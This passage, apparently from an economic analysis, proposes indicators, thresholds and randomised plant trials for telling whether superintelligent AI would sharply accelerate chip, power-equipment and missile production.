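- AI that predicts a fab's yield accurately without running wafers
- concrete that reaches full strength in hours instead of weeks
- a way to print advanced chips without EUV machines that firms can scale up quickly
- past cases, in industries such as aircraft or drugs, where automation removed the need for repeated physical trials

He currently sees no plausible route to any of the breakthroughs. Predicting yield would matter most, because it would remove the long trial runs. Faster concrete would save only weeks at a time on a project that lasts years. Anyone can look for past cases now. Nuclear warheads are only a partial case, because their simulations rely on past test explosions.

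### Robots and output from existing plants

The robot indicator is the share of hours of skilled work, such as welding, wiring and machining, that robots do without a person controlling them. Employers could calculate it from machine logs and timesheets, counting the hours people spend supervising and repairing the robots against the total. Without such data, the nearest substitute is the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) count of factory robots.

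The world's factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to IFR (2026). That is about one for every 66 manufacturing workers, and most of the robots do repetitive work. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, more than the 575,000 IFR had forecast. American installations rose by 11 per cent to 38,000, according to IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). At 9 per cent a year, the stock takes eight years to double. Doubling it in two years would require at least 2.5 million installations a year, about four times the 2025 figure.

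Output per unit of installed capital could change before robots arrive in large numbers. For a missile plant, this is the number of accepted missiles a year divided by the replacement cost of its buildings and machines. ASML's plan to expand production within its existing clean rooms is a rough example. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) puts the growth at about 30 per cent in each of two years. That would mean 69 per cent more machines a year from the same floor space, though suppliers may have to add capacity.

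### Signs in national statistics

In Binder's model, an economy heading for rapid growth shifts its output heavily towards machinery, so machinery's share of output is a good indicator of capital-goods investment. Official statisticians publish the data with a delay.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows 12 related measures. It compares each with the range expected if the measure had stayed around its 2010 level. A reading in the top fifth of that range counts as mild evidence of an AI-driven transformation, and one in the top twentieth counts as strong evidence. In July 2026, two measures gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab concluded that there was no decisive evidence overall.

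If nothing had changed since 2010, two or three of the 12 measures would be expected to reach at least the mild level by chance. Six did, but this is weak evidence about AI because the method also counts the continuation of an old trend. The two strong readings are for capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research, both of which were rising long before modern AI.

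The lab's most relevant measure for this dispute is the share of spending on a product that goes to capital, including capital used by suppliers. Suppose a machine costs $100. Its maker pays $40 to workers, keeps $20 as a return on its own capital, and spends $40 on parts. If the parts maker splits its $40 equally between workers and capital, capital receives a total of $40, or 40 per cent. A share of 100 per cent would mean that machines were reproducing themselves without paid labour. In electronics the share is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any sector is below its peak earlier this century.

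National statistics could also miss a real change. Epoch AI warns that measured GDP growth could fall during full automation. The economists Coyle and Poquiz argue that official figures struggle to capture changes in quality and in production processes. For example, if a new seeker made each missile twice as likely to hit, a count of missiles would not show the improvement.

### Thresholds

The two sides have not agreed on what would settle the matter. The table gives suggested thresholds for two years after superintelligence comes into wide use in industry. They are judgements, set roughly where a one-year doubling and a continuation of present trends would diverge. Readings between the thresholds would not strongly favour either side.

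| Indicator | Latest reading | Favours the fast view | Favours the slow view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design freeze to first accepted missile | No general series | Under 12 months | Over 24 months |
| Physical tests per qualified design | No general series | Down by three-quarters, with no more failures in service | Down by less than a quarter |
| Groundbreaking to production, chip fabs | 19 to 21 months in the fastest countries, to 2020 | Under 12 months at several sites | Still 18 months or more |
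| Wait for a large power transformer | Two to more than three years | Under one year while deliveries rise | Over two years |
| EUV machines per year | About 65 expected in 2026 | 200 or more | Under about 125 |
| Robot share of skilled-trade hours | No general series | Over 25 per cent | Under 5 per cent |
| Output per unit of capital in busy plants | No general series | Doubles | Rises by less than a quarter |
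| Machinery's share of American output | 1.1 per cent in 2017 | Doubles | Hardly changes |

### Other reasons production might speed up

Investment could produce many of the same changes as AI. Hitachi Energy's head said $9 billion had been committed to easing equipment shortages. Rystad expects new transformer factories to open in 2026 with a combined capacity of nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes (a measure of how much power transformers can handle). Waits for transformers could therefore shorten in 2027 even if AI contributed nothing.

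Waiting times can also fall without any increase in production. American utilities stockpiled pole-top transformers in 2022 and 2023 and then ordered fewer, so waits for that type fell. Waiving permit rules can let a plant open sooner without speeding up construction, so analysts should time permitting and construction separately.

Longer shifts and lower standards are easy to mistake for better management. Suppose a missile plant's yearly output rises from 1,000 to 2,400 after it adopts AI. The plant also has 25 per cent more machines and runs each for 60 per cent more hours, which together would double output. The remaining rise is 20 per cent. If inspectors had also relaxed their rules, so that 5 per cent more missiles passed, AI could have raised hourly output per machine by at most about 14 per cent. The longer hours might also be due to AI if it trained the second shift.

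### Comparing plants with and without AI

A randomised trial could separate these causes. A defence ministry could pair plants that make similar parts and have similar equipment, backlogs and staff. It would toss a coin to decide which plant in each pair got an AI management system, and offer both plants the same money, working hours and exemptions from rules. If output rose by 50 per cent in the plants with AI and 30 per cent in the others, AI would have made output about 15 per cent higher than it would have been without it.

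The trial could be small if the fast view is right. Suppose the difference in growth within a pair typically varies by 20 percentage points for reasons unrelated to AI. Reliably detecting a 10-point AI effect would take about 32 pairs, but three would be enough to detect a doubling. If every plant must eventually get the system, the ministry could choose at random which get it first. The US Navy could have introduced its planning software to shipyard suppliers this way.

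Plants in a trial must not compete for the same scarce parts. A plant that uses AI to buy parts might get castings by outbidding a plant without AI, and the trial would then show a gain even though total output had not risen. Randomising whole supply chains would avoid much of this problem, but few weapons have enough separate supply chains.

Weapons programmes are harder to compare because they may start from different points. GAO reports that 18 of 40 programmes on the Pentagon's fast-track route since 2018 began with immature technologies, and many of them struggled to deliver. The F-15EX fighter started with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. If managers gave AI only to programmes like the F-15EX, it would look far more effective than it was. Smaller trials could avoid this problem. For example, engineers could design replacements for 40 obsolete electronic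 parts, using AI for a random half, and record how long each replacement takes to pass its tests.

### Which numbers would change first

Forethought expects AI-directed human workers to raise output before robot factories do. If so, the first signs should be higher output from existing plants and less time needed to qualify a redesigned part. Waits for equipment would shorten next, once suppliers had expanded. The robot share and machinery's share of output would rise after that, followed by national energy use. Binder expects energy output to take years to double even after full automation, so a flat reading after one year would not be evidence against his forecast.

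Military secrecy could hide several of the early changes. GAO's portfolio leaves out classified programmes, which make up a substantial part of military spending. Of the 75 major programmes it does cover, 15 have a classified date for first use or no date at all. A government could also conceal its missile output, its test results and the robots inside its arms plants.

Large new plants are harder to hide from satellites, and ASML reports its sales to investors. Civilian markets might also reveal a secret buildup, because civilian customers would wait longer for transformers and machine tools if a government diverted them to arms factories. Longer waits could therefore be a sign of military expansion rather than slow production.

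### Why slow change today proves little

No factory had superintelligence in 2026, so both sides would expect most of these indicators to look much as they do. Forethought also expects rapid industrial growth to begin only after AI has improved greatly, and to be slower than the improvement in AI.

Today's readings should do little to change anyone's mind. Suppose someone thinks the fast and slow views are equally likely, and puts the chance of seeing little change by 2026 at 85 per cent if the fast view is right and 95 per cent if the slow view is. Seeing little change should lower their confidence in the fast view only from 50 to 47 per cent. If they instead saw equally little change two years after factories adopted superintelligence, when the chances might be 10 and 90 per cent, their confidence should fall from 50 to 10 per cent.

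Some claims about AI can be tested sooner because they don't depend on superintelligence. Current software can redo a shipyard's schedule in minutes, and AI can help engineers replace an obsolete chip. If shipyards that use such tools well for several years still lose as many hours to late parts as shipyards without them, that would be evidence against the large gains that proponents of the fast view expect from AI managers.
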